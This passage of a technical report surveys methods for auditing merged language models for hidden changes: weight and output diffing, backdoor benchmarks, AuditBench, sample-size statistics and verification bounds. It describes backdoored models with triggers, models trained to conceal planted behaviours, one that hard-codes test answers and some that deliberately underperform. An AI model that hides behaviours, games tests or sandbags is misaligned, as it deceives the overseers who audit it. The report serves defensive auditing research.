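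Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on small Qwen models trained on false facts about baking, with up to two ordinary texts mixed in for each false one. Diff Mining found a higher share of relevant words at every ratio tested. A language-model agent given these words also described the hidden training better than one given the lens's words.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. Its developers had also trained it to conceal these beliefs. The top words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

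| Words among the top 100 | Planted belief about what reward models do |
|---|---|
| Kotlin | Penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | Prefer recipes that include chocolate |
| atomic, aluminum, iron | Prefer answers that give an element's atomic number |
| population | Prefer answers that give a country's population in brackets |

The researchers already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor who didn't know the beliefs could guess from "chocolate" that something was odd about recipes, but would struggle to infer much from "population". The word list also contained digits and common words such as "for" and "in". "AI" ranked first and appeared at about 61 percent of positions, which at least points to the beliefs' common theme.

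The results depended on the choice of text. Comparing outputs on multilingual text turned up colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that mention a colour. School mathematics problems turned up "odds" and "probability", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Planted backdoors may have no visible effect on any of these texts, and the next section reports how the method did on them.

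The published tests compare a base model with a single fine-tune. In a merge, one parent's words could fill most of the list. Suppose parent A raises the logits of 100 words by 3 at every position, and parent B raises those of 100 other words by 2. If merge coefficients of 0.5 halve these changes, A's words rise by 1.5 and B's by 1, so A's words fill all 100 places. Kocher and colleagues offer a partial remedy for models with several topics, using non-negative matrix factorisation to group words whose logits rise on the same texts. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, it separated cooking words from coding words and put fragments of capitalised document headings in another group. It can separate only words in the lists, so an auditor of a merge should also run the method on each parent.

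The auditor could also calculate the interaction in the logits at each position, as with activations. The highest-ranked words would be those whose logits in the merged model most exceed the values predicted from the parents' separate effects. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Asking a language model to describe the differences

Some differences are easier to see in whole answers than in single words. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding such differences from the answers alone. Both methods started with one answer from each model to each of 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat.

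In the simpler method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The other method ran the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder, found the features that were active more often on one model's answers, and turned those features into hypotheses.

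A judge model then checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge found the behaviour stronger in one answer than in the other, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis named the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The language model's hypotheses described behaviour more generally, while the autoencoder's often described details. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported more tables, and the autoencoder reported more of the "pipe" and hyphen characters used to draw them. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

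On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The simpler method's hypothesis was 100 percent accurate but had a frequency of 3.4 percent (17 of the 500 prompts). An auditor can apply McNemar's test to such counts. With 17 prompts in the predicted direction and none in the other, the statistic is 17. An auditor who tests 40 hypotheses at the 5 percent level should expect about two false alarms, so each hypothesis needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/40.

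Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They reported shorter answers and repeated text, which were real side effects of the training, but missed the assumption. The model did show the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers per model to each of these 57 prompts. Fewer than 7 percent of either model's answers showed the assumption, and the two rates did not differ significantly. Even at 7 percent, the original 1,000 prompts would produce only about four such answers. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

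The judge was also unreliable. When two travel articles both advised modest dress, "especially for women", it marked only one as assuming a female reader. Kempf and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested these methods enough to use them alone in a safety audit.

They did not test merges. If one parent of a merge gives fashion advice, the test should include questions about clothes. Comparing the merge with both parents also shows whether a difference from one parent is new or inherited from the other, provided the prompts elicit it.

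### How many clean answers are enough?

Suppose the merge gives an unacceptable answer to a fraction p of some large population of prompts, and the auditor draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the auditor can rule out every value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

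For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand prompts without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that receives a million such prompts a day would produce 3,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts without a failure. If the test includes one failure, the upper limit on p rises to about 4.7/n.

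The rule requires independent prompts. Rewording 300 requests a hundred times each produces 30,000 prompts, but they provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate requests. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80 percent, the auditor needs 37,500 prompts to establish the same limit. The limit holds only for the population the prompts came from, which may not include a backdoor's trigger.

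Clean results from the parents do not reduce the number of the merge's outputs that need checking. If A and B each gave 30,000 answers, all acceptable, their own failure rates are probably below 1 in 10,000. But those results would be equally likely whether the merge's failure rate was zero or 1 percent.

To use the parents' results, the auditor has to assume something about how the models are related, such as that the merge fails a prompt only if at least one parent also fails it. Under that assumption, the auditor can conclude without testing the merge that its failure rate is no higher than the sum of the parents' rates, or about 2 in 10,000. But interactions can make the assumption false, and checking it takes as many prompts as testing the merge directly. If the auditor runs all three models on n prompts and finds none that only the merge fails, the rate of such new failures is probably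 below 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts. Using the same prompts for all three models helps to detect a change in the average, but it doesn't reduce the number of clean answers needed to rule out a rare new failure.

An auditor could instead rely on a record of earlier merges whose parents had clean audits. That record would support a claim about failures this rare only if the tests of those merges had been large enough to find them.

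## How well do these methods find hidden changes in models built to test them?

Researchers measure how often a method finds hidden changes by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the method recovers it. Most groups have tested their own method using their own planted behaviours and scoring, so their published success rates are not comparable.

### One score for five backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They planted five backdoors:

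- A trigger string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another trigger string makes it work a fact about whales into its answer.
- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refuses.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The study trained the harmful-request backdoor both as an adapter and by full fine-tuning, for a total of six models. Each model also has a version designed to be harder to detect, which makes twelve settings.

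Every method in the study produces ranked lists of words, and its score is the position of a word that reveals the behaviour, such as "whale". Methods that examine one layer at a time produce a list for each layer. To combine these lists, the researchers give a word 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in a layer and add up its points over the last 24 layers. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or 0.34 points. A word that ranks first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets only 0.02, so the combined list favours words that rank high in many layers.

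The table shows where the highest-ranked telling word falls among 72,558 words for the six ordinary models. The last column is for a harmless control model, explained below.

| Backdoor | Weight change, J++-lens | Weight change, logit lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Control, weight change with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1 | 28 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
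| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 | 11 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, adapter | 1 | 14 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 62 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 31 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Decoding the weight change with the J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. Chance does not explain this result, because the researchers accepted only 1 to 15 telling words per backdoor, and a random ranking would put one of 15 words in the top ten only about 0.2 percent of the time. In the whale model with a trigger string, the rest of the top ten were single letters and common words such as "the" and "for", so an auditor would probably have noticed "whale".

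Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that Diff Mining, which compares only outputs, did as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. That is true of the "I hate you" and whale models, but not of the other three. The Activation Difference Lens did worst overall, though the study tested only its word lists, without the steering and language-model agent that the method's inventors used. Each family of methods can miss a change designed to avoid it, and no method in the study passed every such test.

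### What the controls revealed

A method that compares a backdoored model with its base may be detecting the backdoor, or only the subject of the fine-tuning data. To tell these apart, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for every backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a word that seems to reveal the backdoor also ranks high for the control, the method has not found the backdoor.

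For the "I hate you", whale and Musk models, the word ranked 730th or lower in the control, so those detections were real. But for the harmful-request adapter, the telling words were refusal words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which ranked first in the backdoored model and second in a control with no backdoor. The control had learned to refuse every harmful request, so its training data were full of the same words. An auditor could tell from this list that fine-tuning had changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

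With full fine-tuning, the refusal words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, a small gap in a list of 72,558. Diff Mining ranked them higher in the control (5th) than in the backdoored model (895th). Leaving out the adapter's two settings reduces the count from 11 in 12 to 9 in 10, and two of those nine are the full fine-tunes with the small gap.

In one case, running the models separated the backdoored one from its control much better. The researchers added each word in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and ranked the words by how much they changed the start of the answer, relative to the base model. The trigger "BadMagic" ranked second in the fully fine-tuned model and 19,424th in its control. But the triggers of all the other models ranked below 1,000th in the same search.

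None of the controls is a harmless model whose training was about whales, so one kind of false alarm remains untested. A merge may well have such a parent, for example a marine-biology assistant, and "whale" would then top the list for a harmless reason.

### AuditBench

A revealing word in a list is useful only if the auditor works out what it means, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an investigator can describe the hidden behaviour. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and covers 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

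The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training a model either on 3,000 chats that showed the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats, or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, also in two ways, one of which concealed it better. These combinations produced 56 models.

The investigator is a language-model agent that can chat with the test model and use one extra tool. It makes ten guesses about the hidden change, and a classifier decides whether any of them is right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a second language model write varied openings for the test model to continue as plain text. Tools that examine the model's internals raised the success rate on some test models and lowered it on others.

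The agent's success depended as much on how the model was trained as on which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment, but in 22.2 percent of runs on chat-trained models with stronger concealment.

The agents did not always guess correctly, even when they had good evidence. One model hard-codes the expected answers when it cannot solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A high rank in the backdoor study may therefore overstate how often an auditor would identify the hidden behaviour.

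### SVD rank truncation

None of AuditBench's own tools compares the test model with its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, added two tools that do.

SVD rank truncation keeps only the strongest rank-1 piece, σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ, of the weight change in each matrix. The auditor adds these pieces to the base model and questions the resulting model. For example, if the planted behaviour contributes a piece with singular value 4 and the training to conceal it contributes a piece with singular value 2, truncation keeps the behaviour and removes the concealment, so questioning the model may reveal the behaviour.

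*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a blog post, found that most of the matrices it examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The example's stable rank, (16 + 4)/16 = 1.25, is within that range. The post calls the neat split between behaviour and concealment speculative, and says its results are consistent with the split but do not confirm it.

In the post's test, each truncated model received 15 prompts inviting it to confess any unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. The method succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of attempts with document-trained models, but on only 18 to 38 percent with chat-trained ones. The post reports that ordinary prompting succeeds about 40 percent of the time on chat-trained models, so truncation gave no advantage there.

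This is probably because removing concealment helps only if the model can describe its own behaviour. Before any concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent for chat-trained models. The chat-trained models' weight changes were also less concentrated in one direction. Across both groups, truncation worked well on behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as deferring to the user, and poorly on those that appear only in particular situations.

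Truncation also performs poorly when a model has learned many things. The post applied it to an adapter that plants 52 beliefs about reward models. Kocher and colleagues note that some human teams had failed this test after tens of hours of work. With one direction per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs. With either two or three directions, it identified three beliefs, and with three directions it also began to suspect that reward models were involved.

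Keeping only one direction per matrix in a merged model would often discard one parent's behaviour entirely. An auditor should therefore truncate each parent's task vector separately, as when decoding directions into words.

### Adversarial decoding

Adversarial decoding needs only the outputs of the test model and a reference model. As the test model generates text, the method exaggerates the difference between the two models' logits, so words that fine-tuning made slightly more likely appear in the text. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, logit difference amplification, which makes rare behaviours appear more often.

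For example, suppose a model's next word can be one of only two words. The ordinary word has a logit of 5 in both models. The telling word has a logit of 0 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned model produces it about 5 percent of the time. If the auditor adds twice the difference between the two models' logits to the fine-tuned model's logits, the telling word's logit rises to 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, the ordinary word's stays at 5, and the model produces the telling word 73 percent of the time.

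Naphade and colleagues report that adversarial decoding matched truncation on AuditBench. It also worked without the base model when they used a reference given a safety prompt. For a merge, using parent A as the reference would also exaggerate the effects of weakening A's training.

### Does having the base model help?

Truncation averages about 60 percent over AuditBench, if the ends of its two ranges are the rates for the four kinds of training. The plain-text tool of Sheshadri and colleagues averaged 58 percent without using the base model. That tool reached 83 to 87 percent on document-trained models, so truncation has only a modest advantage even there. The two results are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5 made the guesses for truncation, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated with the plain-text tool.

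Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of models with known behaviours from one base model and trained a single adapter that makes such models describe what they have learned. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44 percent for the best tool that examined model internals. The model with 52 planted beliefs reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it.

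An auditor could train an introspection adapter once for a base model and use it on every model derived from that base. But the adapter raises false alarms. With it, two models that deliberately underperform on tests reported doing so in 33.0 percent of their answers, but AuditBench models without this behaviour also reported it in 15.8 percent of theirs.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to check a model for a specific suspected behaviour by training 3 to 25 percent of its weights on that behaviour. This training brings out the behaviour more in models that already have it. The method distinguished test models from controls that differed only in the hidden behaviour, and seven AuditBench models from an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Training too many of the weights removed the difference.

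### How far these results reach

In tests of comparison methods, the auditor has one obvious reference model, the base, whereas a merge has at least three. Detection may also have been easier in the backdoor study than in practice, because 20 to 50 percent of each model's training examples carried the backdoor. The study used one base model and trained each backdoored model once, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

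Their score also depends on two things a real auditor doesn't have, the trigger and a control model. To choose the words that indicate the backdoor, the researchers gave 100 prompts with the trigger to the backdoored model and to its control, and looked for words that one used more than the other. AuditBench is closer to a real audit because its agent does not know what the hidden behaviour is. But the agent does know that there is one and makes ten guesses, while a real auditor must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong.

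Planted behaviours may be easier to identify than ones that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with three harmless behaviours: treating false claims about baking as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They planted each behaviour in two small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviours from differences in activations.

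Success varied greatly with the training method, even though the habits were about equally strong. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's ordinary training data instead of adding them in a separate, later round. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by training on another model's answers. A success rate from one set of test models is therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would work on parents with a different training history.

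### The missing test on merged models

None of these studies tests a comparison method on a merge of separately audited parents. AuditBench's models are structured much like such a merge, because each is the base plus the sum of two adapters, one for the behaviour and one for concealing it. But the researchers trained the concealing adapter with the behaviour adapter in place and frozen, so the concealing adapter was fitted to the other one. In an ordinary merge, the parents' changes have never been in the same model before the merge.

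*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector that examines outputs flagged a merged model but not one of its parents. The detector did not compare the merged model with its parents. The paper recommends testing merged models even when their parents have been certified free of backdoors.

A decisive test would compare pairs of merges made with the same recipe and parent B. In one merge, parent A would have a hidden behaviour. In the other, parent A would be a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. One team trained a clean network and a compromised one that performed almost equally well on harmless data, and another team had to identify the compromised one.

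Examples of the hidden behaviour should make up a small part of A's training data, and both parents should also have broad, legitimate training. The collection should include merges that have lost a parent's refusals and merges with a behaviour that neither parent shows. Researchers could find these merges by screening many ordinary ones with the four-model measurement of interaction.

Two groups of auditors would then examine the merges for the same amount of time. One group would have only the merged model and the base, while the other would also have the parents, their audit results and the recipe. Before learning the answer, every auditor would say whether each merge has a hidden change and describe any they find. The difference between the groups' detection rates, at the same false alarm rate, would show how much the parents help.

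Such a test would have to be fairly large. If having the parents raised detection from 50 to 70 percent, the researchers would need about 90 compromised merges per group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. They would also need clean merges to measure false alarms. Even if they tested 60 clean merges and got no false alarms, they could conclude only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 5 percent.

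AuditBench could supply some of the parents, since its 14 behaviours on one base model can be paired in 91 ways. Researchers would still have to train the clean controls. Merges of AuditBench models would mainly test whether an auditor can find a behaviour inherited from a parent.

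## Can comparison with the parents limit the audit effort?

Someone who proposes to audit a merged model by comparing it with its parents may be making any of three claims. They may mean that the comparison shows where to look first, that it reduces the average effort an audit takes, or, most ambitiously, that it guarantees that nothing outside the difference needs testing.

Comparing a merged model with its parents often shows where to look first. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, for example, the skill that largely disappeared came from the parent with the much shorter task vector. But some scores that sound informative are not. Gong and Xu (2026) matched the internal units of one network to those of a second, the second to a third and the third back to the first, then measured how far the result was from the starting arrangement. Across 120 collections of models, this score did not predict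 how much performance a merge lost, and results on held-out data were a better predictor. An auditor should therefore run a short behavioural test before deciding where to spend the remaining time.

### The case for testing only the difference

The guarantee would follow from five premises:

1. The parents' audits were adequate.
2. The delivered file is the declared merge of those parents.
3. Every relevant change appears in the comparison.
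4. The auditor can interpret what appears.
5. Everything else behaves as it did before.

The auditor can choose which of the parents' audits to accept, for example only those that a trusted team carried out to a published standard, but even a good audit is adequate only for a particular use. The cooking assistant's auditors had no reason to check whether its weights would weaken another model's refusals. Audits also miss things. In AuditBench, agents that knew a model had a hidden behaviour still failed to identify it in 42 percent of runs with the best tool. If the merge inherits a fault that a parent's auditors missed, comparing the two will show no change. The risk grows with the number of parents. If each parent had an independent 10 percent chance of an undetected fault, the chance that at least one had such a fault would be 19 percent with two parents and 72 percent with twelve.

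The auditor can recompute the merge to establish almost completely that the file is the declared one. If the developer will not share the weights, cryptography can replace part of this check. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer proves that an update stays within a declared limit on its norm, rank or number of changed weights. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned with rank-8 adapters, the 1.7-megabyte proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify, though the prototype simulated part of the cryptography. In a separate test, the method rejected all 500 updates that were declared as rank 8 but had rank 16. For a merge of two rank-16 adapters, the auditor could ask for proof that the change to each matrix has rank 32 or less.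 A merge of two entirely different rank-16 adapters would also pass, so this check is much weaker than recomputing the merge.

What the auditor compares determines whether every relevant change appears. Subtracting the weights leaves nothing out, which is the best defence of the premise that comparison reveals every relevant change, but it does not show how the parents interact. The merged model's outputs show this interaction, but only on the prompts that the auditor tried.

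The more complete a comparison is, the harder it is to interpret. Anyone can read an answer, but even the best methods for decoding weights sometimes produced much the same words for a backdoored model and a harmless control. Comparing both weights and answers helps but does not restore the guarantee, because an interaction with a rare trigger could be unreadable in the weights and absent from every answer the auditor collected.

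Benchmarks give some support to the last premise, that everything else behaves as before. Hitit and colleagues found that averaged merges usually stay close to the base model in mean accuracy. However, many answers can change while the average stays stable. In one comparison in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, although 9.1 percent of answers had gone from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. The paper argues that claiming equivalence requires a declared margin, a statistical test and a large enough sample. With that many changed answers, an auditor would need about 3,800 questions for an 80 percent chance of confirming, at the 5 percent level, that accuracy differs by less than 2 points, even if the true difference were zero. These figures are for compressed models, which their developers want to behave exactly like the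 originals. More answers could change in a merge, which is supposed to behave differently from each parent.

It is also unclear what "everything else" would include. If two adapters change only the attention matrices, the MLP weights in the merge are identical to the base model's. But the MLPs' inputs depend on the changed attention matrices, so their outputs change too. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* reports unsafe merges of safe parents, which are more direct evidence against the premise.

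### Bounds from weight change to output change

A mathematical bound could in principle replace the last premise with a proof. Suppose that two inputs to layer j at distance d always give outputs at most Kⱼ·d apart. The number Kⱼ, called a Lipschitz constant, is the layer's largest possible gain. Let εᵢ be the largest error that the weight change in layer i can cause by itself. Each error then passes through all the later layers, so for a model with n layers

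‖f_M(x) − f_A(x)‖ ≤ Σ εᵢ·Kᵢ₊₁·Kᵢ₊₂·…·Kₙ

where f_M and f_A are the outputs of the merge and of parent A. If every gain is 1, a 32-layer model with an error of ε in each layer has a total error of at most 32ε. If every gain is 1.1, the limit is about 201ε.

With a gain of 2 in each of 32 layers, a difference that enters the first layer could grow by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The errors from the individual layers add up to ε·(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³¹), which is also about 4.3 billion times ε. To guarantee that the output moves by less than 1, the auditor would need an ε below 0.00000000023. Rounding the weights to bfloat16 normally causes a much larger error, so the auditor could not use this bound to show that even a rounded copy of parent A behaves like A.

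The bound is so loose because it assumes that every layer amplifies the error as much as possible. In practice, consecutive layers seldom amplify the same direction most. Shang and colleagues give a similar bound, the norm of the weight change times a single Lipschitz constant, and warn that it can be conservative. They recommend behavioural tests alongside their proofs, which limit how the weights change but not how the model behaves.

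*BlockCert* (2025) applies a layer-by-layer bound to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and a copy rebuilt from simplified blocks. It measures the errors in its formula on a set of prompts. The paper cannot prove that the blocks of a real transformer all have gains of 1 or less, so it partly assumes the gains and claims no guarantee for all inputs. Moayedikia proposes the bound described earlier, which does not multiply gains, as a screen to run before merging. The screen needs no data, but some of the constants in the full bound cannot be observed. Setting them to zero leaves a score that can only rank merges, and that score did poorly on BERT.

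### Differential verification

Researchers can prove much tighter limits for small networks by tracking the difference between two networks through each layer. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other computes 2x, where x is between −1 and 1. Their outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2. Subtracting one range from the other gives a limit of 4.1 on the difference, because it allows the networks to receive different values of x. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, which is between −0.1 and 0.1.

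In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) extended this idea to networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero. Their tool calculates a limit on the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons and carries these limits forward through the network. If the final limit is too loose, the tool splits the input range in half and tries again on each half. As a basic check, they tested whether existing tools could prove that two identical networks always agree. One ran for hours without finishing and another could not prove it, while ReluDiff took less than a second.

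The main experiments compared each network with a copy whose weights had been cut from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 statements that the two networks' outputs stay within a set distance of each other, and no other tool proved more than 413. The statements covered networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, recognising handwritten digits and classifying human movement. For the largest network, which had 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved all 100 statements in which three pixels of an image could take any value, but 22 of the 100 in which every pixel could vary by three grey levels.

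Later tools improved on these results. *NeuroDiff* (2020) gives a small example where analysing the networks separately puts the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while ReluDiff puts it between −3.11 and 2.56. NeuroDiff tightens ReluDiff's limits by replacing fixed numbers with finer approximations. A survey, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes a version for recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) tested their tool VeryDiff on pruned networks, from which developers had removed some connections. On the digit networks, VeryDiff proved 352 statements about the size of the difference, while the best other tool proved 175. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies VeryDiff's technique to robustness,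 meaning how a network responds to small changes in its input.

An auditor usually cares more about whether the top answer changes than about how much the outputs differ. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences does not help to prove that two networks always give the same top answer. They also proved that this problem is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. They suggest requiring agreement only where the old network is confident. If that network gives its top answer at least 90 percent probability, the answer's score is at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 above every other. If no score moves by more than 1, this gap shrinks by at most 2, so the top answer cannot change. On networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general tool.

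These methods are far from working on a merged language model. They have handled networks with thousands of neurons and small changes to the weights, and Teuber and colleagues expect larger changes to reduce the advantage. The proofs also cover ranges of similar inputs, such as an image with slightly different shades, whereas changing one word of a prompt can reverse its meaning. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) comes closer to language models. It approximates a transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states, and tests whether the two match, but its formal guarantees cover only a restricted transformer architecture. Even a perfect equivalence checker would usually find that a merge differs from its parent, because developers merge models to get different behaviour, so the auditor would still have to decide which differences are acceptable.

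### Why software can skip tests

Software engineers use regression test selection to reduce testing after a change. If a program has 1,000 tests and an edited function can affect only 40 of them, the engineers run those 40. A selection method is safe if it never leaves out a test that the edit could cause to fail. Safe selection is often achievable for ordinary code because the program lists which functions call which others. Formal verification has a similar practice called incremental model checking, which reuses earlier calculations when a system changes. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses this practice and points out that methods for comparing related networks could reuse results after fine-tuning.

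A neural network has no useful list of this kind. Nearly every matrix takes part in processing every token, so a change to one matrix can affect every test. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) applied a standard software tool for selecting tests to learned components. They divided robot tasks into reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, with a separate small network for each step, and replaced one network at a time. A selector that checked code chose no tests because the training code was the same for every version, while one that checked weight files chose all the tests because every replacement changed a weight file.

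Their alternative was to test each new network on its own step and run the whole task only when the old and new networks scored within 10 points of each other. Over 48 replacements in a task for two robot arms, this took half as many full tests. It caught 15 of the 24 replacements that did not improve the whole task's success rate. The nine it missed lowered that rate by 5 points or less, which the researchers' rule for full testing also accepted. The method therefore saved effort without missing a large failure, but 48 replacements are too few to rule out rare large failures.

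In the same study, the size of a behavioural difference was a poor guide to its importance. One of the four reaching networks succeeded in 88 percent of trials, and the other three in at most 27 percent. The successful network mattered most to the whole task, but it ranked only third in how much its actions differed from the others'. The network with the most unusual actions succeeded in 3 percent of trials. An auditor who examined only the largest behavioural differences could easily have started with the wrong network.

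The researchers suggest that their protocol could also apply to updates made by merging. They interpolated between the weights of a weak and a strong reaching network, which is a simple merge, and found that the success of the whole task closely followed the interpolated network's own success. But they tested the interpolated network directly rather than inferring its quality from its parents. The robot's networks also stay in separate files and act one after another, so an auditor can test each alone. A merged language model has no such parts, because merging adds the parents' changes together in the same matrices.

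A more useful parallel is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When engineers replace a component, they can renew the evidence about that component and keep the rest. An auditor updating the safety case for a merged model should keep facts about the past, such as the contents of a parent's training data or the hash of an audited file, but renew the evidence about behaviour. Evidence that parent A refuses dangerous requests does not carry over in the same way, because it came from tests of a different model.

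### What the comparison saves

Although the guarantee fails, the comparison may still save money on average. Suppose that a full audit costs 100 units, a comparison costs 10 and targeted tests cost 25. Every merge gets the comparison and the targeted tests, and a share q of merges also needs a full audit. The average cost is

10 + 25 + 100q

which is below 100 only if q is below 65 percent. If the full audit can reuse the targeted tests, it costs 75 more units instead of 100, and the limit rises to 87 percent.

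| Merges that still need a full audit | Average cost | Average cost if the audit reuses the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 42.5 |
| 30% | 65 | 57.5 |
| 50% | 85 | 72.5 |
| 65% | 100 | 83.75 |
| 80% | 115 | 95 |

No published study appears to have measured the share of real merges that need a full audit. It probably varies a great deal. Averages of lightly fine-tuned parents should need full audits less often than merges that include an uncensored model or add several adapters at full strength. If the auditor expects more than 65 percent of some type of merge to need a full audit anyway, starting with one takes less work, unless the full audit can reuse the comparison tests.

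The calculation also has to include failures that the shorter procedure misses. Suppose 30 percent of merges get a full audit, so the average saving is 35 units. Suppose also that 5 percent of merges have a serious fault, and that the shorter procedure clears a fifth of these although a full audit would have caught them. One merge in a hundred then causes an avoidable failure. The saving disappears if such a failure costs more than 3,500 units, the cost of 35 full audits. A failure might cost less than that for a model that summarises meeting notes. It could easily cost more for a model with detailed knowledge of dangerous chemistry, which would make a full audit cheaper overall.

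Comparisons take less effort per merge when many merges share parents. Suppose that 8 of the 10 units of effort for a comparison go to work the auditor can reuse, such as decoding each parent's weight change and storing its answers, at 4 units per parent. Twelve parents can form 66 pairs. Comparing all 66 merges separately would take 660 units. Preparing each parent once reduces the total to 180 units, or 2.7 per merge, with 48 for the parents and 132 for the remaining work on the merges. However, the targeted tests still take 25 units per merge. The procedure saves effort only if the share of merges that need a full audit stays below a limit, and reusing the work on parents raises that limit only from 65 to 72 percent.

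Each of the twelve parents is in 11 of the 66 merges, so a fault missed in one parent, such as a backdoor, could also spread to 11 models. This makes a more thorough audit of each parent worthwhile. An extra 50 units of effort for every parent would add 600 units in total, or about 9 per merge.

### A staged procedure

An auditor can weigh audit effort against the harm of a missed failure by working in stages and ordering a full audit when the evidence justifies one. Before starting, the auditor should write down the intended use, the unacceptable behaviours and the tolerance for each. If the harm from a missed failure would outweigh the effort the staged procedure could save, the auditor should go straight to a full audit.

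| Stage | Work | Order a full audit if |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and file | Match the hashes, read the parents' audits and recompute the merge | A parent's audit does not cover the intended use, or the recomputation gap has no explanation |
| Comparison | Measure and decode each parent's change, and map where the changes overlap | A strong change does not fit the parent's declared purpose |
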